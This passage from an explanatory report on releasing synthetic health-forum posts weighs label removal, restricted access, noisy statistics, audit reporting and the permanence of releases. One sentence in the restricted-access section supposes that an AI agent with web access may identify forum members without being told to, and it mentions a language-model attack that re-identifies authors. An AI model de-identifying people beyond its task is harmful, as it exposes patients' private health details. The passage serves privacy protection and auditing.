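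Removing account labels keeps more of the text but prevents researchers from seeing whether a patient's insomnia began before or after a change of dose. They also can't tell whether 50 complaints came from 50 patients or one, so they may overstate how common a side effect is. An attacker can still regroup a patient's posts by style or shared facts, as the worked example shows.

Restricting access to qualified researchers can allow the dataset to keep more detail. The operator can require them to work on its own server and forbid them to identify anyone, combine the dataset with other data or pass it on. It should also restrict AI agents with web access, since an agent may identify someone without being told to. However, researchers have to apply and wait for access, and those without an established institution may get none. The restrictions also make it harder for other teams to check the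 results.

It's unclear how far contracts can make data legally anonymous when it still looks identifiable. The EDPB's 2024 opinion treats limited access and legal safeguards as relevant. In the Google case, the European Commission was deciding how the company should share users' search data with competing search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, even for click data that it called highly unique. But Talus warned that the measures might not be enough in other circumstances, so a forum operator can't assume that copying the contract would make its own file anonymous.

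Publishing only statistics protects writing style best, because the public receives no sentences. Small counts can still expose someone, so the operator can add random noise under differential privacy. If each member can change one count by at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives ε = 1. If a member can contribute to 20 counts, the same guarantee for the whole table requires a standard deviation of about 28. With that much noise, a total of 900 patients with nausea is still useful, but a total of 15 with a rare reaction is too small to distinguish from the noise. Researchers also lose the patients' wording, which was their reason for wanting posts.

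### What to report with a release

Readers who learn only that a file "passed privacy testing" don't know which attacks it resisted. The EDPB's opinion lists documents that regulators should ideally look for, including the threat model, the test results, and an account of who ran the tests, when and how. A release statement can summarise these documents without publishing details that would help an attacker.

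The statement should first describe the assumed attacker, in particular whether they have the model, how much of a member's real writing they have, whether that writing comes from the same forum, how many synthetic posts they combine and whether they can search the web. It should then explain how the auditor chose the controls and how many there were.

The statement also needs results for the worst-affected members. An attribution rate of 39% could mean that every member has a 39% chance of exposure, or that an attacker can always trace 39% of members and never the others. The auditor can distinguish these cases by repeating the attack on different random samples of each member's posts and reporting how many members it traces almost every time. The statement should give separate results for heavy posters and people with rare conditions, unless a group is so small that publishing its results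 would expose someone.

Failed versions belong in the statement too. An operator who keeps changing a file until a test passes may eventually pass by luck, so readers need to know how many versions the auditor tried. If possible, the auditor should keep some members and controls untouched for a final test. For the restricted file in the worked example, the statement might read:

The audit assumed an attacker who had the synthetic posts and a fifth of a member's real posts from the same forum, but no access to the model or web search. It randomly assigned 2,500 of the 5,000 members to a control group, whose posts the model never received. At a threshold that flagged 7 of 740 controls (0.9%), the attack flagged 11 of 740 members in the training group. Nine of those 11 had written more than 100 posts each. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, but about 12 members could be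 exposed. Three earlier versions failed because they contained copied passages or could be attributed to members. After the last test, the operator deleted nine posts that combined facts in ways that could identify someone.

If the operator claims differential privacy, the statement should also give ε, δ and whether the guarantee applies to each post or each member. It should name the base model and mention that the model's pretraining data may have included the forum.

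### Why a release is permanent

Once people have downloaded a public file, the operator can take down its own copy but can't delete theirs. Other organisations may have included the posts in new datasets or trained models on them. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tracking the lineage of synthetic data, meaning where it came from and how people use it. This helps an operator contact known recipients, but not anonymous downloaders.

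Attacks improve after a dataset is released, but the released file stays the same. For example, an audit that used only the older matching method in Lermen and colleagues' study would have missed almost everyone their language-model attack could identify. Attackers can also get new writing to compare with the dataset. Ruth may start a blog under her own name in 2028, and an employer could then compare it with synthetic posts published in 2026.

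Differential privacy partly avoids this problem because its limit also covers future attacks. Without such a guarantee, the only evidence about a file's privacy comes from past tests. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) therefore recommends reassessing anonymised datasets periodically. Reassessing a public file can reveal a new danger but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

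This is a strong reason to restrict access at first when the results are uncertain. In the worked example, the operator can give the university access for one year and repeat the attribution tests with current models before renewing it. If the new tests identify members, the operator can close the server.
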